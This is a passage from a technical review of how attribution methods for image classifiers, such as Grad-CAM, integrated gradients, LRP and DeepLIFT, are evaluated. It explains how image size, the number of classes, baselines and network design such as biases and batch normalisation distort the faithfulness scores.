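| MNIST network of Ancona and colleagues | 28×28 | 24×24 to 28×28, depending on padding | about 1 |
| CIFAR-10 network of Ancona and colleagues | 32×32 | 10×10 to 16×16, depending on padding | 4 to 10 |
| VGG11 as shortened by Rao and colleagues | 32×32 | 4×4 | 64 |
| VGG16 | 224×224 | 14×14 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 224×224 | 7×7 | 1,024 |

One cell of ResNet50's grid covers as many pixels as an entire CIFAR-10 image. On the small MNIST network, Grad-CAM's map has almost the same resolution as the image, so it loses the blurriness Grad-CAM is known for. A test on that network would show little about how a coarse map performs.

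A deep ImageNet design leaves a very coarse final grid when run on small pictures. VGG11, a shallower relative of VGG16, would reduce a 32×32 picture to a 2×2 grid by its last convolution, so a Grad-CAM map could do little more than distinguish the picture's four quarters. Rao and colleagues removed the last two convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and kept a 4×4 grid. This made the explanation methods usable at the final layer, but the classifier was no longer the standard VGG11.

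Enlarging the grid to the size of the image adds no information. A deletion test needs a rank for every pixel, and within a cell those ranks come from interpolating between neighbouring cells. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that its maps, made with a 14×14 grid, identified the part of the hand that mattered but could not resolve the edges of single fingers.

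Sharper maps are not necessarily more faithful, though. In the same work, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, produced compact maps confined to the fingers. Across 200 test images, these maps did worse than those from ordinary Grad-CAM on every faithfulness score. When the classifier received only the region Grad-CAM++ marked, its confidence fell by 97% on average, because it had also been using the surroundings.

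Some of the disagreement between explanation methods with fine and coarse maps comes from the difference in resolution. Rao and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into one image and measured how much of a map's positive importance fell on the photograph of the class being explained. On VGG19, the scores of integrated gradients and Grad-CAM on the same composites had a rank correlation of 0.30. Blurring the integrated-gradients maps with a window 129 pixels wide raised the correlation to 0.78. On ResNet152, the same blur raised it only from 0.16 to 0.48, so resolution explains less of the disagreement there.

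*Learn to Rank* (2026) notes that most explainers for vision transformers also produce maps that are coarse when enlarged, because they assign importance to whole patches. On a 224×224 image, a transformer with 16×16 patches has the same 14×14 grid as VGG16. *Learn to Rank* trains a separate network to produce pixel-level maps that follow the outlines of objects. The training uses smoothed versions of the deletion and insertion scores, so good results on those two scores are weaker evidence than they would be for an explainer built without them.

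### Sensitivity-n on large images

Deletion tests mostly evaluate the top or the bottom of a ranking. Ancona and colleagues wanted a test of the importance values themselves and proposed Sensitivity-n. An explainer satisfies it if, for every set $T$ of $n$ pixels, the importance scores in the set add up to the fall in the class score when those pixels are removed:

$$\sum_{i \in T} R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_T = 0]})$$

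Sensitivity-$n$ requires the scores of any $n$ pixels to add up to the drop in the class score when those pixels are removed. Occlusion with single pixels satisfies this for $n = 1$ by construction. Integrated gradients satisfies it when $n$ covers the whole image, which is the completeness property. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the explainers they compared can satisfy it for every $n$ unless the classifier behaves linearly. For example, suppose either of two pixels is enough to keep the class score at 10, and removing both lowers it to 0. Then $n = 1$ requires each pixel to have a score of 0, but $n = 2$ requires their scores to add up to 10.

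In practice the test measures how closely the equation holds. Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of $n$ pixels from an image and computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation. They averaged the correlation over a thousand images and repeated the process for values of $n$ from one pixel to about 80% of the image.

One hundred sets of pixels are very few for a photograph. A digit has 306,936 possible pairs of pixels and a photograph about 1.26 billion, and the number of larger sets grows far faster. Gevaert and colleagues say the estimate gets worse with image size because of this growth, but that can't be the full explanation, since a random sample of 100 is about as precise for a huge population as for a moderately large one. A second problem is that large random sets of pixels are nearly all alike.

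Suppose a dog fills 30% of the picture and the test removes random sets of pixels, each covering 15% of the image. The dog's share of the removed pixels typically ranges from 26% to 34% in a 784-pixel image, but only from 29.5% to 30.5% in a 50,176-pixel image. In the larger image, every set removes almost the same amount of the dog, which leaves little variation for a good map to predict. With 100 sets, chance alone can easily move a correlation near zero by 0.1 in either direction.

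Gevaert and colleagues therefore proposed Seg-Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of superpixels:

$$\mathrm{SegSens}_n = r\left(\sum_{l \in L_i} e_{S^l},\; m(x)_c - m(x_{S^{L_i}})_c\right)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation over 100 random sets $L_i$ of $n$ superpixels, and $e_{S^l}$ is the average importance in superpixel $l$. The second term is how much the output falls when the classifier receives the image without those superpixels. In the dog example, removing 15 of 100 equal superpixels would typically remove 19% to 41% of the dog, so the sets differ enough to test the map.

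Gevaert and colleagues compared the two versions by computing each score 100 times on the same 256 images and dividing the squared mean by the variance. This signal-to-noise ratio was higher for the segmented version on every dataset. The gain was small on the 28×28 and 32×32 images and large on ImageNet and two other collections of 224×224 photographs. On the large images, the segmented score also ranked the explanation methods more consistently from one image to the next.

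A steadier score isn't necessarily more accurate, because two maps with the same average in every superpixel get the same score, however much they differ within each superpixel of roughly 500 pixels.

### Fitting one experiment to three image sizes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, ran into most of these problems in a single experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their infidelity score resembles Sensitivity-n but uses a squared error in place of a correlation:

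$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

$I$ is a random change to the image, $\Phi$ is the map and $f$ is the classifier's output. The map predicts that the output will change by $I^T\Phi$, and the score is the average squared error of that prediction, so a lower score is better. Yeh and colleagues argued that removing scattered pixels from an image destroys little information while their neighbours remain, so they removed random squares instead. They also computed the map that minimises the score.

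| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the removed squares, in pixels | 1 to 10 | 1 to 15 | 10 to 30 |
| Largest square, as a share of a 28×28, 32×32 or 224×224 image | 13% | 22% | 1.8% |
| Infidelity of integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Infidelity of KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not reported |
| Infidelity of the minimising map | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Only comparisons within a column of the table are meaningful, because the squares cover a much smaller share of an ImageNet photograph than of a CIFAR-10 image, and the networks differ too. Integrated gradients appears far more faithful on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but these differences could account for the gap.

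Finding the minimising map requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per pixel. This matrix has about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit and 2.5 billion for an ImageNet photograph, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Yeh and colleagues grouped ImageNet pixels into 2×2 superpixels, which cuts the number of features to 12,544 and the matrix to a sixteenth of its size. They estimated the map from 20,000 random changes, or about 25 for each unknown value on MNIST and 1.6 on the grouped photographs. Without grouping, the photographs would have had more unknown values than random changes.

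Yeh and colleagues report that KernelSHAP produced only random noise on ImageNet, even with the 2×2 superpixels, and they left its results out. It had been second only to the minimising map on both small datasets, so the ImageNet column lacks the strongest existing competitor. Gevaert and colleagues did run KernelSHAP on ImageNet, but they used much larger superpixels, which made the map coarse.

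### Scores for simplicity

Size can also distort scores computed without running the classifier, such as sparseness, complexity and effective complexity, the three that Klein and colleagues used to measure conciseness. On ordinary images the three agreed almost perfectly. LRP ranked first of 17 explainers on all three, followed by DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Grad-CAM had an average rank of 12 and Grad-CAM++ had an average rank of 14.

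Klein and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with the maps themselves, in which Grad-CAM's patches looked more localised and less noisy than the speckle of the pixel-level explainers. They suggest the mismatch arises because the scores treat pixels individually and ignore where they lie. A map with 50 bright dots scattered over a photograph has 50 important pixels, while a map with one bright Grad-CAM cell has at least 256 on VGG16 and 1,024 on ResNet50. The single patch therefore counts as more complex, although most people would find it easier to read. On the small MNIST network a cell is about one pixel, so the penalty nearly disappears.

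That fits what Klein and colleagues suspect about larger images, although they did not test small ones for comparison. Grain also cannot explain the whole ranking, because expected gradients, which gives each pixel its own value, came last on all three scores. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images.

### Images larger than ImageNet's

Recent work uses images much larger than 224×224, which further increases the computation needed to explain them. One family of methods searches for the most informative regions step by step, testing every remaining region before picking the next. This takes up to 5,050 runs with 100 regions and about half a million with 1,000. *PhaseWin* (2026), which proposes a faster search, describes this computation as especially restrictive for high-resolution images and dense superpixels. It adds that methods needing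 less computation often lose some of the faithfulness that makes the search attractive.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) explains classifiers for gigapixel images, such as microscope slides of tissue. A gigapixel image has as many pixels as about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. At this size, what an explainer can find depends largely on the number of runs, so the paper gives competing methods about as many runs as its own. On synthetic images, it sets that number separately for each model and image size.

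The paper also changes how it scores the maps. A common localisation score is the probability that a random pixel inside the target has a higher importance than a random pixel outside it. Almost any map does well by this measure on a gigapixel image. If the target measures 100×100 pixels and the map marks a uniform blob of 1,000×1,000 pixels around it, the score is above 0.999, because nearly all the other pixels lie outside the blob. The paper therefore compares the target only with its neighbourhood, which in this example is a window of 900×900 pixels. The blob fills this window, so its score drops to 0.5, the same as chance.

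## What the number of classes and the image content change

ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as MNIST or CIFAR-10. That alone can change a deletion score if the test records the softmax probability. Suppose the target class leads each of the other $C-1$ classes by the same margin $D$. Every rival then has the logit $S_c - D$, and the softmax gives

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{e^{S_c} + (C-1)\,e^{S_c-D}} = \frac{1}{1+(C-1)\,e^{-D}}$$

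If deleting some pixels cuts the lead from 10 to 5, the probability falls from 0.9996 to 0.943 with 10 classes, and from 0.957 to 0.129 with 1,000. A deletion test would therefore show very little effect with 10 classes and a near-total loss with 1,000, for the same drop in the logit. The probability reaches one half when the lead equals $\ln(C-1)$, which is 2.2 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

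The number of classes can reverse the ranking of two maps. Suppose a test deletes three batches of pixels from an image whose class starts with a lead of 10. Deleting pixels in map A's order causes one large early drop in the lead, and deleting them in map B's order causes a slow decline that ends lower.

| | Lead after each batch | Average probability, 10 classes | Average probability, 1,000 classes |
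|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 5, 5, 5 | 0.943 | 0.129 |
| Map B | 9, 6, 1 | 0.736 | 0.394 |

A lower average is better, so map B scores better with 10 classes and map A scores better with 1,000. In a real network, the competing classes do not all have equal scores, and a few close competitors can matter more than hundreds of distant ones, so the size of the effect is hard to predict for a given testbed. Image size usually changes along with the number of classes, but CIFAR-100 allows a partial check on the effect of class count because it has the same image size as CIFAR-10 and ten times as many classes.

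The number of classes also sets the chance level. A classifier that assigns every class the same probability gives each one 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.1% on ImageNet. LIME's insertion scores in the 2021 *Benchmarking and Survey* are 0.41 on CIFAR-10, about four times chance, and 0.34 on ImageNet, 340 times chance.

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues found a related effect among networks that all had 1,000 classes. They compared five ordinary ImageNet networks with five of the same designs trained on images altered to fool them. This training lowered the networks' confidence, in ResNet50's case from an average of 0.89 to 0.56. The less confident networks all had better deletion scores and worse insertion scores than the ordinary ones. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88.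 For a photograph of a pay phone, two versions of GoogLeNet yielded similar-looking maps, yet one version had the better deletion score and the other had the better insertion score. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs.

### Explaining a logit or a probability

Recording the logit avoids this problem, but it changes the question. The gradient of the probability, which Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, involves every class:

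$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

Separating the target from its rivals gives an equivalent form:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c(1-P_c)\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{k\neq c}\alpha_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{P_k}{1-P_c}$$

The term in brackets compares the pixel's effect on the target class's logit with its average effect on the logits of the other classes, where more probable classes get more weight. If a patch of fur raises all the logits equally, the gradient of the target's logit may be large there, but the gradient of its probability is zero.

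The factor in front, $P_c(1-P_c)$, shrinks as $P_c$ approaches 1. At a lead of 10, it is about 0.0004 with 10 classes and 0.04 with 1,000. It is the same for every pixel, so it does not change the ranking within a single gradient map. It does affect methods that average gradients over several images, such as integrated gradients, because it determines how much each image contributes.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to logits, partly because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from image to image. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image but have very different logit gradients. They recommend probabilities for integrated gradients but make an exception for Grad-CAM, where the probability gradients can vanish when the network is nearly certain.

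*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite pattern in its tests. Methods of the Grad-CAM type did better on probabilities, and methods that integrate gradients did better on logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated. Software can also make the choice unnoticed. PyTorch classifiers usually end at the logits, so tools such as Captum often explain a logit even with methods designed for probabilities, as Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?*

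### Dog breeds and the minimal subset

ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, while CIFAR-10 has one class for all dogs. Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives a photograph a logit of 12 for "bullmastiff", 10 for "boxer" and 0 for each of the other 998 classes. The table shows two possible deletions.

| | Bullmastiff logit | Boxer logit | Probability of bullmastiff | Probability of either breed |
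|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 12 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| After removing evidence for a bullmastiff | 9 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| After removing evidence against a boxer | 12 | 13 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Both deletions remove most of the probability of "bullmastiff", but the network still classifies the image as a dog. A probability-based test would treat the removed pixels as decisive, although they only distinguish two breeds. A logit-based test would show no effect from the second deletion, because the bullmastiff logit stays at 12 even though the predicted class changes.

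Gevaert and colleagues, who record logits in their deletion test, introduced the Minimal Subset score to catch such changes. It removes pixels in order of importance and records the smallest number whose removal changes the predicted class:

$$\mathrm{MS}_{\mathrm{Del}} = \min\{k : \arg\max m(x_k) \neq \arg\max m(x)\}$$

The insertion version adds pixels to an empty image until the network predicts the original class. A smaller number is better in both versions. The softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the result is the same for logits and probabilities.

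The score still depends on the set of classes. If the boxer class is only two logits behind the top class, a few pixels may be enough to change the prediction, whereas with one class for all dogs, the prediction would change only once the dog itself was removed. A small minimal subset on ImageNet may therefore mean only that the photograph has a close rival class. The score also ignores everything after the first change, and computing it can take one run of the network per pixel. In the ImageNet trial by Gevaert and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored clearly worse than DeepSHAP on the deletion version, as it did on IROF.

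### Asking why one class rather than another

Another response is to change the explanation to a contrastive one, which answers a question like "Why Bullmastiff, rather than a Boxer?" instead of "Why Bullmastiff?" AlRegib and Prabhushankar contrast these two questions in a 2023 lecture.

Wang and Wang build a contrastive map by subtracting the rivals' maps from the target's map, using the weights $\alpha_k$ above. They prove that, for gradient methods, this is equivalent to explaining the target's probability, up to a factor common to all pixels. In their opening example, a classifier gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.22 for that class and 0.73 for northern fulmar. Grad-CAM's logit maps for the two classes both covered the bird. Blurring the pixels that counted against "albatross" should have raised its probability. The probability rose to 0.84 when those pixels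 were identified from the contrastive map, but fell below 0.05 when they were identified from the logit map.

Wang and Wang repeated the test with VGG16 on five datasets of similar classes, such as birds, cars and food, using images whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1. For the birds, the second-ranked class started with 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. Keeping only the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as supporting that class, and blurring the rest, raised its share to 41% with logit maps and 78% with contrastive maps. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) obtained 46% and 76% in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, although they could not make the heatmaps look like the originals and found an error in one of the published equations. The test suits contrastive maps because it measures the balance between two classes, which those maps are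 built to explain. Wang and Wang report that logit maps locate objects better, and they recommend choosing between the two according to the purpose.

The number of classes also affects how to contrast a class with its rivals. Subtracting a plain average of all the rivals' maps hardly changed the result for the 200 bird species, because so many maps largely cancelled each other out. Subtracting only the strongest rival's map ignored the third-ranked class. *DiffCAM* (2025) explains how an image differs from a reference group that the user chooses, either a whole class or a selected set of images.

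### A digit on a blank field

An MNIST digit lies on a uniform black background, so black is a natural value for an empty pixel. If black is also stored as zero, any explanation method that multiplies by the input gives the background a score of exactly zero, so it cannot mark the empty space that distinguishes a 7 from a 9. The formulas that Ancona and colleagues collected show that this applies to gradient × input and ε-LRP, and to integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and single-pixel occlusion when they use a zero baseline.

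When a method multiplies by the input, its maps take the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned. Ancona and colleagues note that this multiplication often sharpens a map, and that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image. This also complicates the randomisation test, which checks whether a map changes when random weights replace the learned ones, because the digit's outline can remain after the replacement.

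Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed how much depends on storing black as zero. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same digits stored from −1 to 0. The second network had the same weights, with the constant terms in its first layer adjusted to cancel the shift:

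$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{T}m, \qquad m = -1$$

The two networks produced identical outputs for corresponding images, and their gradients were identical too. Several explainers nevertheless gave different maps:

| Same map for both networks | Different maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient × input |
| Guided backpropagation | LRP |
| Integrated gradients, darkest pixel value as baseline | Integrated gradients, zero as baseline |

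In the second network, the background is −1 and a fully white stroke is 0, so gradient × input gives the stroke no importance but can give some to the background. A zero baseline is therefore a white image. The MNIST experiments of Shrikumar and colleagues and of Ancona and colleagues also differ in the value they use for black.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image, and this constant shift also changed the attributions from integrated gradients with the black baseline. They computed another shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit without changing the network's prediction. Of the attribution methods tested, only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the way the data vary, was unaffected by this shift.

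The integrated gradients map stays the same if the baseline image receives the same shift as the data, because neither the difference $x - x'$ nor the gradients along the path change. This also works for the checkerboard and the cat. The experiment therefore shows that keeping a fixed baseline is risky when the data's encoding changes, rather than that every version of the method is faulty. Gradient × input has no separate baseline to adjust. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to cancel a known shift, but warn that this would not cover every possible transformation.

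### Photographs have no neutral colour

Knowing how the pixels are stored does not settle the baseline for a photograph, because black can be part of the object. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, applied integrated gradients with a black baseline to an ImageNet photograph of a killer whale, and the map left out the black parts of the whale. Any constant colour causes the same blindness to pixels of that colour. They went through the alternatives:

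- The image furthest from the original in pixel values avoids the blindness, but it carries a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy gives little importance to pixels that resemble their neighbours.
- Random noise can match a pixel by accident, so it works better as an average over many samples.

Expected gradients averages over training images instead. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) found that this often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background.

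The problem was still unresolved in 2026. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) still used an all-black image as its baseline for integrated gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18. It scored them with DiffID, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Explainer | Zero | Average colour | Blur |
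|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients (the paper's own) | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The paper's own method varied least, but the three explainers ranked differently under each baseline. Standard integrated gradients came last with the zero baseline and second with the blur baseline.

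In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 explainers on ResNet50 and ImageNet with 11 ways of replacing deleted pixels, and found that the deletion ranking also depended heavily on the replacement method. A linear model shows why. If the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, setting pixel $i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$, so gradient × input gives the best possible order. Adding random noise to the pixel instead changes the output by $w_i$ times the noise, whatever the pixel's original value, and Picard and colleagues prove that plain gradient maps are then optimal.

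Gevaert and colleagues had reported that deletion scores on ImageNet with constant, blurred and random replacement values correlated strongly, at 0.75 to 0.87. The two findings are compatible because Gevaert and colleagues computed the correlation across images and averaged it over explainers. It shows that an image with a low score under one replacement value usually has a low score under another, but two explainers can still swap ranks when the replacement value changes.

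Insertion rankings were more stable in the tests by Picard and colleagues, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the network had been trained on. The network usually predicted some class confidently even for an image made up entirely of replacement values, so the curves need not end at chance level. Filling the deleted areas with realistic content creates another problem, because if a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it, the program that fills those areas will put the snow back.

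Picard and colleagues propose computing an image that brings the activations just before the network's last layer close to zero. These images differed greatly from one network to another, and they conclude that no single image can represent "nothing" for every network. A fixed grey or black value may therefore remove more information from VGG16 than from ResNet50, or the reverse, even for the same photograph.

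### Centred objects and crowded photographs

ImageNet photographs tend to show a large object near the middle, so locating the object is a weak test of an explainer. Nourelahi and colleagues cite a result by Choe and colleagues in which a blob with its peak at the centre, which uses neither the image's content nor the classifier, located the object in about 52% of ImageNet images. For their own tests, Nourelahi and colleagues removed images in which the object's bounding box covered more than half the picture. On the remaining images, Grad-CAM located 62% of the objects, while LIME, integrated gradients and a SHAP method located 43% to 45%. These scores are not directly comparable with the blob's 52%, because the blob might do worse on the remaining images. Testing the blob on the same images would show how much of an explainer's score comes from the object's usual position.

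Many ImageNet photographs also contain more than one object, although the standard labels name only one. Nourelahi and colleagues excluded images with several bounding boxes because their labels were ambiguous. With a softmax, a second object also affects the explanation of the first. If a photograph of a dog with a ball has logits of 10 for "dog" and "ball" and 0 for every other class, the probability of "dog" is 0.49. Removing the ball lowers the "ball" logit to 0 and raises the probability of "dog" to 0.96, but the "dog" logit stays at 10. A map that marks the ball as evidence against "dog" is therefore correct for the probability and wrong for the logit. An MNIST image contains a single digit, so objects do not compete in this way there.

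## What the network's design changes

The usual MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are much smaller than VGG16 but similar in design. In all of them, the layers form a single chain, the hidden units are ReLUs, and max pooling shrinks the feature maps. None has skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it to theirs. The original VGG16 also has no batch normalisation, a step that rescales each feature map. ResNet50 has both, and vision transformers rely on attention, which mixes information between patches of the image.

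Explanation methods that only alter the image, such as occlusion and LIME, run the same way on all these networks. Methods that work backward from the output have to pass through every layer, which is unusually easy in a plain chain of ReLU layers. Such a chain also makes several of these backward methods hard to tell apart.

### One calculation under several names

Ancona and colleagues wrote gradient × input, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT in a common form. Each multiplies weights and slopes along every path from a pixel to the class score, adds up the paths, and multiplies the sum by the pixel's value (DeepLIFT uses the pixel's distance from the baseline). They differ only in the slope they use at a unit with total input $z$ and output $f(z)$:

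| Explainer | Slope at each unit |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $f'(z)$ |
| ε-LRP | $f(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT | $\big(f(z)-f(\bar z)\big)/(z-\bar z)$ |

Here $\bar z$ is the unit's total input when the network receives the baseline image. For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, the same as the ordinary slope, so ε-LRP equals gradient × input on ReLU networks. This is the first half of their Proposition 3. The second half concerns networks that have no biases (the constants that units add to their weighted inputs) and whose units all output 0 for an input of 0. In these networks, an all-zero baseline makes every $\bar z$ and $f(\bar z)$ zero. DeepLIFT's slope then becomes $f(z)/z$, so DeepLIFT equals ε-LRP.

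A network with two hidden units, A and B, shows both halves. Its inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 3, \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2) = 1, \qquad S = A + 3B = 6$$

The gradients are 5 and 2, so gradient × input gives 10 and 2. ε-LRP starts from the 3 points that each unit adds to the score. A's inputs contributed 4 and −1, which total 3, so they receive those amounts. B's inputs contributed 2 and 1 and its bias −2, for a total of 1, so B's 3 points are split into 6 and 3 for the inputs and −6 for the bias. The first input ends up with 4 + 6 = 10 and the second with −1 + 3 = 2, the same as gradient × input.

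DeepLIFT notices that B is switched off at the zero baseline, where its total input is −2. Between the baseline and the real input, that total rises by 3 but B's output rises by only 1, so the slope is one third. The inputs then get 6 and 0. If the bias of −2 disappears, B becomes 3, the score becomes 12, and the difference between the methods vanishes:

| Explainer, zero baseline | Importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the bias | Without the bias |
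|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| ε-LRP | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 and 0 | 10 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 and 0 | 10 and 2 |
| Occlusion of one input | 6 and 2 | 9 and 2 |

ε-LRP matches gradient × input only if the bias receives a share of the relevance. Software that leaves out the bias would divide B's 3 points into 2 and 1, and report 6 and 0.

The match also depends on the ReLU. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 for an input of 0, so at a total input of 0.01 the ratio $f(z)/z$ is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. When Ancona and colleagues trained MNIST networks with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth relative of the ReLU), ε-LRP concentrated the importance on a few pixels and produced no meaningful map. Whether a researcher rejects ε-LRP or finds it exactly as good as gradient × input can therefore depend on the activation function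 in the test networks.

### Networks without biases

VGG16 has biases, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are not equivalent to gradient × input on that network. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) measured how much biases matter by training three ImageNet networks with and without them.

In a bias-free network of ReLUs and max pooling, doubling all the input values doubles every unit's total input. The same ReLUs stay on, the same values win the max pooling, and the class score doubles:

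$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x) \quad \text{for } \alpha \ge 0$$

The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the straight line from the zero image to the real one. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along that line, so a single gradient computation gives the exact result. The score grows in proportion to the input along this line, so the saturation that integrated gradients was meant to fix cannot occur. The toy network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ saturates only because of its two constants.

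| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Gap between integrated gradients and gradient × input, with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap is the mean absolute relative difference between the two maps. Small gaps remain because Hesse and colleagues approximated the integral numerically. Removing the biases lowered VGG16's accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points, while the ResNet variant lost the most, 1.44 points.

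Integrated gradients and gradient × input produce different maps on ordinary VGG16 but identical maps on a bias-free network. Hesse and colleagues scored both methods on their bias-free AlexNet by masking the least important pixels first and tracking the logit. Both scored 7.38, although integrated gradients needed 128 gradient computations per image and gradient × input needed one. Small networks could fall anywhere between these extremes. The near-tie that Shrikumar and colleagues found on MNIST would be expected if their network's biases were small compared with its other inputs, but that would have to be checked on the network itself.

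### Rules that lose track of the class

ε-LRP is only one member of its family, and its maps are often noisy. Many researchers prefer rules that pass back only positive contributions. The simplest, the z⁺ rule, shares out a unit's relevance among the inputs that pushed it up and ignores those that pushed it down:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(w_{ij}h_i)^+}{\sum_k (w_{kj}h_k)^+}\,R_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ above, and $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative values to zero. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that this rule gradually loses the information it starts with. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices maps every starting vector to the same direction.

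Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. An explanation of class 1 starts with all the relevance in the left unit, and an explanation of class 2 starts with all of it in the right. One layer down, the left unit holds 0.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 2. After three layers, it holds 0.504 and 0.496. After 13 layers, the number of convolutional layers in VGG16, the two explanations differ by less than a billionth. If each unit instead passed 150% to one side and −50% to the other, the total relevance would stay the same, but the difference between the classes would double at every layer, so negative shares preserve information about the class, though they also add noise.

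The theorem concerns an infinite product, so Sixt and colleagues measured how quickly real networks approach the limit. They used a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, VGG16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images. They fed pairs of random relevance vectors into the top of each network and measured the cosine similarity within each pair on the way down, where 1 means the same direction. It reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules, including guided backpropagation. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule that equals gradient × input on ReLU networks. The z⁺ rule exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. When they explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, the affected methods returned almost the same picture.

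Researchers had a partial remedy, which was to use the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. This suits VGG16, which has three fully connected layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG16's top layers, the maps did change, though mainly in the brightness of whole areas and not in the detail. The remedy did not solve the problem in ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, so a researcher who tested it on VGG16 alone would have overrated it.

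The fault is harder to notice on familiar test images because each has one labelled object, so a map that highlights the object looks right whatever class it is supposed to explain. Similar maps for two classes do not always indicate a fault, since the evidence for "boxer" and for "bullmastiff" may lie on the same dog. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps less critically, as showing the input information that went into the decision rather than each pixel's influence on it. If that interpretation is right, the maps can still be useful, but a deletion test is the wrong way to evaluate them because it treats them as rankings of influence.

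### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation steadies training by keeping each feature map's values in a regular range. After training it is a fixed formula, with a stored mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and two learned constants:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The shift causes the trouble for LRP. Suppose a unit's inputs contribute 4 and −1, and batch normalisation subtracts 1 from their total of 3, leaving 2. If the software skips the normalisation layer on the way back, the inputs share the 2 in the same proportions and get 2.67 and −0.67. If it treats the subtraction as a bias, the inputs get 4 and −1, and the bias gets −1. The network's output is the same in both cases, but this unit's inputs carry more weight in the second map.

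The usual repair merges the normalisation into the neighbouring layer before the explanation starts. A convolution with weights $w$ and bias $b$, followed by batch normalisation, becomes one convolution with

$$w' = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}(b-\mu)+\beta$$

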